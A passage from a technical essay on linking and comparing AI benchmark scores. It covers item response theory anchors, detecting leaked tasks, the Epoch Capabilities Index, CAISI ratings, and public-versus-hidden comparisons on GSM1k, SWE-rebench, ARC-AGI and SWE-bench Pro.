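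Joint calibration can also change old results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its index of model capabilities, a model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) avoid this with another method from educational testing. When they add a new benchmark, they keep the difficulties of the existing anchors fixed and estimate only those of the new tasks. In tests on about 400 models, 100 anchors per benchmark were enough to predict full scores to within 2 or 3 percentage points.

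Anchors should also cover the whole range of difficulty. Habba and colleagues got much larger errors when they picked the tasks with the highest discrimination instead of a varied set. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking* reports a similar problem with software agents, where choosing the most informative tasks tends to produce a set that is too hard and too uniform.

### When an anchor gets easier

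A custodian that runs the same anchor tasks every year can watch for leaked solutions. New models should do better on all of the anchors, in line with their higher abilities. If one anchor's estimated difficulty falls while the others' stays the same, its solution may have leaked.

In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the usual test for this works badly on AI because nobody knows for certain which models have seen an item. An analyst could guess from training dates, but newer models are both more exposed and more capable, so the effects are hard to separate. The study instead compares each question with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model with the skill should do equally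 well on both, so a better result on the original suggests that the model has memorized the published wording.

Paraphrasing is less useful for a coding agent because rewording a bug report leaves the code unchanged, and an agent that remembers the fix may recognize the code. A custodian can learn more by rerunning an old open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and keep. Because the old model's training ended before the suspected leak, the leak can't have helped it unless it can look up the answer during the test. If the old model now does better on the anchor as well, the harness or the grader has probably changed. If only new models do better, the likely causes are a leak or a real improvement in that skill.

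When an analyst suspects that some anchors behave differently from the rest, the standard remedy is purification, which means dropping those anchors, recalculating the link, and checking all the anchors again. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses three rounds of purification to find questions on which different families of models behave alike. It does this to score models, not to link scales, but a custodian could copy its safeguard of never using a developer's own models to choose the questions used to score those models.

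Purification relies on most of the anchors being sound. If four of the five had leaked, the clean one would be the outlier, and the procedure would remove it.

Anchors, the tasks that a hidden benchmark shares with a public one, carry a serious risk of leaks. The custodian has to either publish some of its hidden tasks or borrow public tasks that models may already have trained on.

### Linking through shared models

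Models that take both the hidden and public suites can link the two scales. Exam boards seldom ask people to take two versions of an exam, because candidates get tired and learn from the first, but a fixed model can take both suites without the first affecting its results on the second. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to link separately calibrated parts of large question benchmarks. The analyst compares each model's ability on the two scales and averages the differences. The suites need no tasks in common, so the custodian can keep every hidden task secret.

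The link now assumes that each model is equally able on both suites, and contamination of the public benchmark violates that assumption. If only one of the shared models has trained on the public tasks, its shift will differ from the others', as the fifth anchor's did, which shows that it has gained more than the rest. If all of them have trained on those tasks and gained equally, the link will attribute the whole gain to easier public tasks, and comparing the shared models won't reveal the error.

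In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to METR's tasks and four public benchmarks at once, although only 51% of the possible results were available. Some of METR's tasks are private, but the fit needs only a record of which models solved which tasks. Among the METR tasks, each extra unit of difficulty was associated with about 2.3 times as much human working time. Given this relationship, a custodian should check the grader if nearly every model fails a hidden task that takes a skilled person ten minutes.

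#### When the harness changes or a model disappears

A model is a good link between the two suites only if it runs as the same agent in both. The best way to ensure this is a bridge run, where the custodian runs a public benchmark under the same harness and limits as its hidden suite. CAISI came close by using one harness for both SWE-bench Verified and its hidden PortBench, but it allowed twice as many tokens per task on PortBench, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

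Public leaderboards mix many harnesses, and few of them share complete agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, get round this by splitting an agent's ability in two:

success probability = σ( θ_model + θ_harness − δ ).

Two leaderboards then need to share only a model or a harness, not the same combination of the two. Ge and colleagues tested this on agents whose model and harness had each appeared in the data, but never together. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the predictions ranked the success higher about 93% of the time, compared with 84% or 85% for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate.

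The formula assumes that a good harness helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models alongside specialized harnesses. The assumption may already be doubtful, since Hardy and colleagues found that the ranking of models often changes when the harness changes.

They also tried to predict results on a benchmark that no agent had attempted, by estimating each task's difficulty from its description, tests and solution. Given one success and one failure on SWE-bench Pro, this method rated the success as more likely only 70% of the time at best, against 91% for a model fitted to the actual results. A description of a hidden suite's tasks is therefore a poor substitute for running shared models on them.

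Shared models also become unavailable when developers retire them, and a developer can change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that IRT can detect such a change from a model's answers. Open-weight models avoid both problems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of them. In Costa's audit of public results, none of the 35 open-weight models had a result on METR's main measure.

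#### How many models a link needs

Hidden and public tasks can be compared by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. When METR revised its task suite, seven of the models in Costa's audit had results on both versions. If the two versions differed only by a constant factor, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would also have twice its horizon on the new one. Costa estimates that it would have 2.3 times the horizon, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. The revision therefore seems to have increased the relative differences between models as well as changing all horizons by a constant factor, so a trend line that joins old results to new ones without adjustment would be misleading.

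Seven models are enough to detect only a large stretch. Costa calculates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a stretch of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take 31 models with the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce the number needed.

Estimating the difficulty of individual tasks is also hard with few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few models or the models had similar abilities. Habba and colleagues found that 25 models were enough for one set of benchmarks, but another needed about 100. All their tests used questions, and agent runs cost far more, so few custodians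 will have results for 100 agents.

If every model solves a task, or every model fails it, the results put only an upper or a lower limit on its difficulty. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved. In a very hard hidden suite, unsolved tasks could make up a large share of the total.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Custodians often publish only average scores, which rules out fitting individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as though it were a single task with partial credit:

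score = σ( α(C − D) )

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between connect them. To keep those connections strong, the fit excludes any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. It also has to set an arbitrary zero and unit, and does so by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

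The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. This version sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope matters a lot when comparing a hidden suite with a public one. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Models at 140 and 150 on the index should be 20 percentage points apart on WeirdML and 47 points apart on ARC-AGI. The gap between two models may therefore be twice as large on a hidden suite as on a public one just because the hidden suite has a steeper slope, even if the suites are equally hard and neither has leaked.

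A hidden suite can join the index by revealing only its average scores, but the method has some weaknesses that matter especially for hidden suites. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the results. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Developers may also report only their best results, and Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

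### What CAISI's ratings assume

CAISI applies the one-parameter model to individual tasks and fits its hidden tasks together with public ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, including cybersecurity and mathematics. CAISI chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and because it predicts results well. The model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, whether the task is a multiple-choice question or a long programming job. Its formula also describes only success or failure, whereas PortBench gives partial credit for the share of test cases that pass. CAISI doesn't explain in either report how the fit handles partial credit.

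CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. This prevents a benchmark with thousands of questions from overwhelming one with a few dozen tasks, but the results also depend on how CAISI draws the domains. If the software domain contained three benchmarks, as it did in the later GLM-5.2 assessment, PortBench had one fifteenth of the total weight. It would have had one sixth if it had been its own domain, and neither weight is obviously right.

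A 400-point difference in ratings means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. Moving the link from 0.34 to 0.6 in the anchor example would make a difference of 45 points, nearly as much as the 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. An ability estimated from 40 hidden tasks alone would have a standard error of about 55 points. Equating corrects for differences in difficulty, but it doesn't make estimates from a small suite more precise.

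### Two abilities on one scale

The Epoch index and CAISI's ratings both describe a model's ability with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that this works fairly well, with some systematic exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity, and on that scale GLM-5.2 matched a more recent American model than the one it matched overall.

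A single scale can hide disagreement between public and hidden results, which is what an outsider is looking for. Suppose a public benchmark has 500 bug-fixing tasks and a hidden suite has 40 tasks that involve translating programs. An invented model, Elm, has an ability of 2 at fixing bugs and 0 at translation, while another, Fir, has 1 at both. If every task counts equally, a joint fit gives Elm about 1.85 and Fir 1.0. If the two suites count equally, both models get about 1.0, even though Fir is well ahead on the hidden suite. The ranking depends on the weights, and neither combined score shows that Elm is poor at translation.

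Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used data from 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between them on eight safety benchmarks. A custodian with ten models could not estimate several abilities reliably, but it could publish each model's score on the hidden tasks next to the score predicted from a fit to the public tasks alone. Elm's score would be far below its prediction, and readers could then ask whether Elm is weak at translation or had seen the public tasks before.

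## Public benchmarks compared with fresh or hidden copies

Elm, the invented model that fixes public bugs well but translates programs badly, may be good at fixing bugs in general, or it may have seen those bugs before. The direct way to find out is to collect new bugs by the same method as the public ones and test the same models on both sets. If Elm has memorized published fixes, it should do worse on the new bugs. Its trouble with translation doesn't affect this comparison.

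It could also do worse for other reasons. The drop from a public test to a copy has three parts:

public score − copy score = dependence on the public tasks + difference in difficulty + chance.

Standard errors show how much of a model's score drop on a copy could be due to chance. It is harder to tell whether the model overfitted to the public benchmark or the copy is harder by accident. One model's drop can't distinguish between these explanations, so the better studies test several models and compare their drops.

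Comparing a public benchmark with a fresh or hidden copy is the most direct way to test whether a score depends on the particular tasks that are public. But it can't show whether either benchmark reflects real work, because the copy is built by the same method and shares that method's faults.

### History: image classifiers, competitions and school mathematics

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new version of each by drawing new photographs from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedure. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet,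 and chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

The order hardly changed. Among about 65 ImageNet classifiers, the leader fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. The two sets of scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

The better classifiers dropped slightly less on the new images. On the fitted line, a classifier that scored 60% on the public images loses 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% loses 11.4. Overfitting should have made later classifiers drop further, because they had had more chances to adapt to the public images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, though they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's score by the same amount.

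They also showed how easily a copy can become harder than the original. To build the ImageNet copy, they paid workers to pick out photographs that showed a given object. When the new set matched the original in how often workers picked its images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they instead used the most frequently picked images from the same pool, it was 2.1 points higher. Both sets had correct labels, and a reader could easily have accepted either as a faithful copy.

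A random split avoids this problem. The competition website Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part, and see only their public score until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in one with 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points of zero, and the gaps went in either direction about equally often. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one hadn't split its data randomly, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets.

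Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores swap places by chance. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), found that public and private scores generally move together over time, with considerable variance.

The Kaggle result eases the concern about developers repeatedly tuning a model against a test score. It is less reassuring for language models because they can train on the test answers, which Kaggle entrants never saw.

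*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public benchmark of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote the new problems to have a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k, where the standard error of a score was at most 1.4 points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

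Contamination had inflated scores, but it did not explain all of the models' performance. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The analysis focuses more on the size of the drops than on the models' rankings, but drops ranging from 0 to 8 points are enough to change the order of models that had similar scores on GSM8k.

The GSM1k team checked the difficulty of their copy in three ways:

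- Nineteen people tried to spot the new problem in groups of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones, so the copy was perhaps slightly easier.
- Two models whose training data is older than GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

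The third check is the most direct, because a model too old to have seen the public tasks should score lower on the copy only if the copy is harder. But models that old solve few tasks in either version. The check is barely usable for coding agents, since SWE-bench came out in October 2023 and earlier models made poor agents.

### Fresh bug reports for coding agents

Two projects apply the same design to coding agents by automatically collecting recent bug reports and their fixes from GitHub. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) ran seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025. The last column of the table gives each drop in log-odds, because a weak model has fewer points to lose.

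| Model | Verified | New issues | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 0.44 |

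The levels fell a lot and the order hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, which gives a Kendall's coefficient of 0.81, and in both pairs the models were within a point of each other on the new issues. The newer DeepSeek model lost the most even in log-odds, as it might if it had trained on more of the public tasks. But the percentages imply that there were only 105 new issues. The difference between the largest and smallest losses, 0.67, is therefore only about one and a half standard errors. (The error margins in the paper are smaller because they cover only the variation between five runs on the same tasks.)

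Badertdinov and colleagues used the same simple harness and instructions for every model, and both benchmarks consist of Python issues with hidden tests, but they didn't match the benchmarks' projects or screening. According to SWE-bench, people reviewed every task in Verified to check that the description was clear and the tests were correct. SWE-rebench relies on a language model trained to imitate those reviewers, which agreed with them only 67% of the time on whether a task's tests were correct. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score even without contamination.

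Scores on the leaderboard have since changed considerably from month to month. AI-Radar reported that in the January 2026 window of 48 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% and the Chinese model GLM-5 solved 42.1%. In the February window of 57 tasks, they solved 65.3% and 62.8%, according to SWE-rebench (2026). Kimi K2 Thinking went from 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 to 1 point behind.

The tasks were new, but the method had also changed. SWE-rebench had dropped its 80-step limit and had started giving agents the names of functions that the hidden tests call. Omitting those names made the `days_late` task unfair, and the same omission may have caused part of the original gap between Verified and the new issues.

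MiniMax M2.5 is a more suspicious case. According to AIgazine, it scored 80.2% on Verified, close to Opus 4.6's 80.8%. On SWE-rebench it trailed Opus by 12 points in January and 11 in February. But each gap is only slightly larger than its unpaired standard error, and the 80.2% was the developer's own figure, so the harness may also have differed.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, reported a larger drop. Their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 issues from 93 Python projects. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness on both benchmarks with identical settings, and it solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new issues. They tested no other combination of model and harness this way, so the comparison shows a difference in scores but can't show whether rankings changed. The team says that the same combination also ranked first on both benchmarks,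 but the Verified ranking came from a public leaderboard whose entries used different settings.

Unfamiliar projects explain little of that 24-point drop. The agent solved 23.0% of the 216 new issues from eight projects already in the original SWE-bench, compared with 18.9% of the other new issues. Zhang, He and colleagues say this difference supports the idea that agents have overfitted to the old projects, but its standard error is about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 216 issues are also a poor match for Verified. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, but none of these issues do, and 85 of them come from the plotting library matplotlib.

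The size of the fix matters much more. The agent solved 48% of issues that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but less than 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. A model that had never seen either test would therefore score much lower on a copy with somewhat larger fixes. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the raw scores without adjusting for fix size.

The researchers checked whether newer issues are harder and found that the success rate stayed fairly steady from early 2024 to early 2025. This is also mild evidence against memorization within the new set, because the model came out in February 2025 and could have trained on many of the 2024 fixes, yet it did no better on them. Memorization could still have raised the SWE-bench Verified score, since SWE-bench's tasks are older and were already a well-known dataset.

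Questioning the models gives better evidence of memorization. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for outside projects. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the same work found that models reproduce SWE-bench's original fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. Contamination therefore seems real, but the two fresh coding benchmarks can't show how many points it adds to scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* rates GSM1k as strong evidence and both fresh coding benchmarks as only "directional", which seems fair because the GSM1k team controlled for difficulty much better.

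Comparing the best models' order on SWE-bench Verified with their order on a fresh test has become nearly pointless. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a leaderboard on which the top two agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks and six others had solved at most 14 fewer. It found no statistically significant difference within any of the 29 pairs it tested. By September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) had scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all with the same harness. Only four tasks separated first place from third, so a different order on a fresh test would be almost no evidence of contamination.

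### The ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

Like SWE-Bench Pro, the ARC Prize's puzzles have public and hidden parts made by the same team. In the first two versions, the solver only has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, so they are not agent benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

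The foundation's early checks on difficulty were limited. Two people tried the original private puzzles, while a separate study tested the public ones with ten workers per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how, for the second version, the foundation tested puzzles on members of the public and removed any that fewer than two people had solved from all three evaluation sets. The two hidden sets contain 120 puzzles each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

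Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports results for one system on both the public and semi-private sets. It solved 76.1% of the public puzzles in his own run and 72.9% of the semi-private ones in the official run. The semi-private score is based on 120 puzzles and has a standard error of 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The system also ran without its model's tools in the official run, because OpenAI's no-data-retention mode, used to protect the semi-private puzzles, switched them off. Land adds that OpenAI's service was unstable at the time. Either problem could have lowered the semi-private score, and a custodian who takes similar precautions with a hidden suite can create a gap between public and hidden scores.

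The drops are larger across the wider literature. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores typically fall by 10% to 20% from public to private puzzles. Only 13 of its 66 papers reported both scores, and the true gap is probably larger, according to the survey. The papers also used different subsets and numbers of attempts, so they are a poor basis for comparing system rankings.

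#### When a model trains on lookalikes

When the hidden puzzles closely match the public ones, a developer can train a model for them without having seen them. The developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of the public set, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The model will then do well on the hidden puzzles because they follow the same patterns. In its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

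A model can score equally well on public and hidden tasks made the same way and still do much worse on other kinds of tasks. The same could happen with code. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, for training as well as evaluation. An agent trained on them has had a lot of practice at that kind of test, even though it may not have seen the new bug reports used in later tests.

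The foundation responds by making hidden tasks deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, has 135 environments, according to the blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and 25 of them are public, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Using different kinds of tasks tests generalization harder, but the public and hidden sets are no longer matched. If Astra scored higher or lower on the public environments, the difference could come from how the two sets were designed, so it wouldn't be evidence for or against contamination.

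## SWE-bench Pro: public, held-out and commercial tasks compared

SWE-Bench Pro has two hidden parts. The held-out part closely matches the public tasks, so comparing scores on the two would be a good test for overfitting. The commercial part comes from private company software, which may simply be harder. Scale AI publishes scores for only the public and commercial parts, and its summary makes the gap between them look much larger than it is.

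### The three parts

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | Nothing |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private code | Scores only |

Scale AI built each task from two consecutive versions of the code in a project's history. The later version had to fix a bug or add a feature, and include new tests that the earlier version failed. The agent gets the earlier version and has to make the new tests pass without breaking the old ones, as in the library example.

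Engineers built a working copy of each project, ran the tests three times, and dropped any that gave inconsistent results. Reviewers removed tests that were too broad or had little to do with the task. The original messages about a change were often incomplete, so writers produced a new problem statement and a list of requirements. They also named any classes or functions that the tests called. For the task on the library's fines, they would tell the agent that the function it had to add was called `days_late`.

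SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger code changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. The average SWE-bench Pro solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own source on the same terms. Scale AI argues that this legal deterrent makes AI developers very likely to leave the code out of their training data, but the licences don't prove that any developer did so. The code in both the public and held-out parts is on the open web. In the held-out part, only the choice of changes and the rewritten descriptions are secret.

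A model that has trained on the published tasks, or been tuned against them, should do worse on the held-out part. A model that has memorized open-source code in general may do equally well on both, and only the commercial part could reveal that. But the commercial projects differ in other ways too. Scale AI says they came from companies it had acquired, startups its employees founded, and purchases. It also says they have complex build systems and layers of dependencies. According to the company, each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, but the commercial repositories average about 15.

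### The missing held-out results

In its paper, Scale AI reserves the held-out tasks for checking whether models overfit to the public ones. The company has published no held-out scores since launching the benchmark in September 2025. On its leaderboard page, as copied in October 2026, it describes the set as reserved for future analysis and internal evaluations and says the results won't appear on its public leaderboards. The overfitting check may have happened privately, but nobody has reported it.

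Comparing a model's public and held-out scores would be one of the more precise tests available. For a model that scores around 50%, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points, before allowing for tasks that share a repository. Scale AI would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 7 points. If it paired results by task, it could detect a difference of about the same size between two models' drops. Scale AI could publish these results without revealing the held-out tasks.

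### The first commercial results

Scale AI ran five models on both the public and commercial tasks, using SWE-agent, an open-source harness. GPT-5 appears twice in the table because Scale AI ran it at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it acts. The standard errors are calculated as if the tasks were independent.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Standard error | Drop in log-odds |
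|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.32 |

Every model did worse on the commercial tasks. Opus 4.1 rose from third place to first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Sonnet 4. The two rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.77 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.6. Two random orderings of six models would reach that Kendall coefficient about 7% of the time. If GPT-5 is counted only once, the Kendall coefficient is still 0.6, but random orderings would reach it 12% of the time.

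These results don't establish that Opus generalizes to private code and GPT-5 doesn't, even though Opus's drop is less than two standard errors and GPT-5's is more than three at either setting. The drops for Opus and GPT-5 (high) differ by only 5.3 points, with a standard error of 3.9, or about 2.8 if pairing helps as much as it usually does. The largest drop in log-odds (Sonnet 4) and the smallest (Opus 4.1) are also only about one and a half standard errors apart without pairing.

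Clustering weakens the evidence further, because each repository supplies an average of 66 public tasks. If the correlation between tasks in the same repository is 0.037, the value used earlier for SWE-bench Verified, the drop for GPT-5 (high) shrinks from 3.7 standard errors to 2.5. The true correlation is probably higher here, because Scale AI found some repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the tasks and others where certain models solved more than 50%. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that GPT-5's success rate varied between repositories with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which seems plausible. At that correlation, no model's drop would reach two standard errors. All six models scored lower on the commercial tasks, which is still some evidence that those tasks are harder, but it is weaker evidence than six independent results because the models attempted the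 same tasks.

#### Did both sets have the same limits?

This comparison is fair only if the agents had the same budget on both sets. The first version of the paper gives a limit of 200 turns, but Scale AI said in a note dated October 3 on its code page that the paper's runs were limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The note doesn't mention the commercial runs separately, but they were part of the same paper. The scores are also consistent with a cap on the commercial runs. Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks without the cap, so 9.1% on the commercial tasks would be surprisingly low for an uncapped run.

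The same limit can hurt some models more on the commercial set than on the public one. If commercial projects take longer to read, agents that are slow to finish will lose the most. Scale AI's analysis of failed public attempts gives weak support for this. GPT-5 submitted no repair in 63% of its failures and Sonnet 4 in 58%, compared with 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% for GPT-4o and 26% for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 also had the largest drops in log-odds. With only five models, this could easily be a coincidence, and the AI judge that classified the failures attributed nearly all of GPT-5's unfinished attempts to trouble with tools.

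### How different limits inflated the gap

In a summary for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Scale AI contrasts the best models' scores of under 45% on the public tasks with under 20% on the commercial ones. The public figure comes from later runs with 250 turns and no cost limit, while the commercial figure comes from the capped runs, so the gap does not show that models lose more than half their ability on private code.

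Sonnet 4 has a public score under both limits, so it shows how much of the contrast comes from the cap:

| Sonnet 4 | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 250 turns and no cost limit | 42.7% | |
| Public, 50 turns and $2 | 17.6% | −25.1 |
| Commercial, 50 turns and $2 | 9.1% | −8.5 |

The smaller budget accounts for three quarters of the 33.6-point gap. The tasks can account for only the remaining 8.5 points, which have the large errors just described.

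Scores can also differ between runs with the same stated limits. Scale AI first reported an uncapped public score of 36.3% for GPT-5 (high) and warned that its initial results might change. Its current leaderboard lists 41.8% for the same model. This 5.5-point difference is larger than Opus 4.1's drop from public to commercial tasks.

Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, repeats the mismatch on a page that copies the commercial leaderboard. It compares GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% with an uncapped public score of 41.8%. It also lists drops of 22.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Those drops are close to the one that the cap alone caused for Sonnet 4, so these two models may also have had a smaller budget on the commercial tasks.

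### Newer models

The best current comparison uses four newer models that ran on both the public and commercial sets in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. The public scores are from Scale AI's leaderboard, and the commercial scores are from Morph's September 2026 copy, which lists the harness but not the turn limit.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
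|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 0.63 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 0.19 |

Each drop has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Muse Spark 1.1 leads on both sets, but the order of the other three models is reversed, so Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings is zero. The reversal is limited evidence of a real difference in order, because the four models are close competitors and the commercial set is small. GPT-5.4's 7.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the public tasks is unlikely to be chance, but Opus's 3.7-point lead on the commercial tasks has an unpaired standard error of 4.2 points, so the two could well be equally good at those tasks.

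GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6. Without pairing the two models' results by task, this difference is 2.2 standard errors, which is too small to be significant for the most extreme of six possible pairs of models. With typical pairing, it would be about 3.1 standard errors, which is large enough. Only Scale AI has the task-by-task results needed to settle this. Opus 4.1 also lost less than GPT-5 in 2025, so the difference may be real. But Anthropic's models don't seem to have a general advantage, since Sonnet 4 had the largest drop in log-odds of all.

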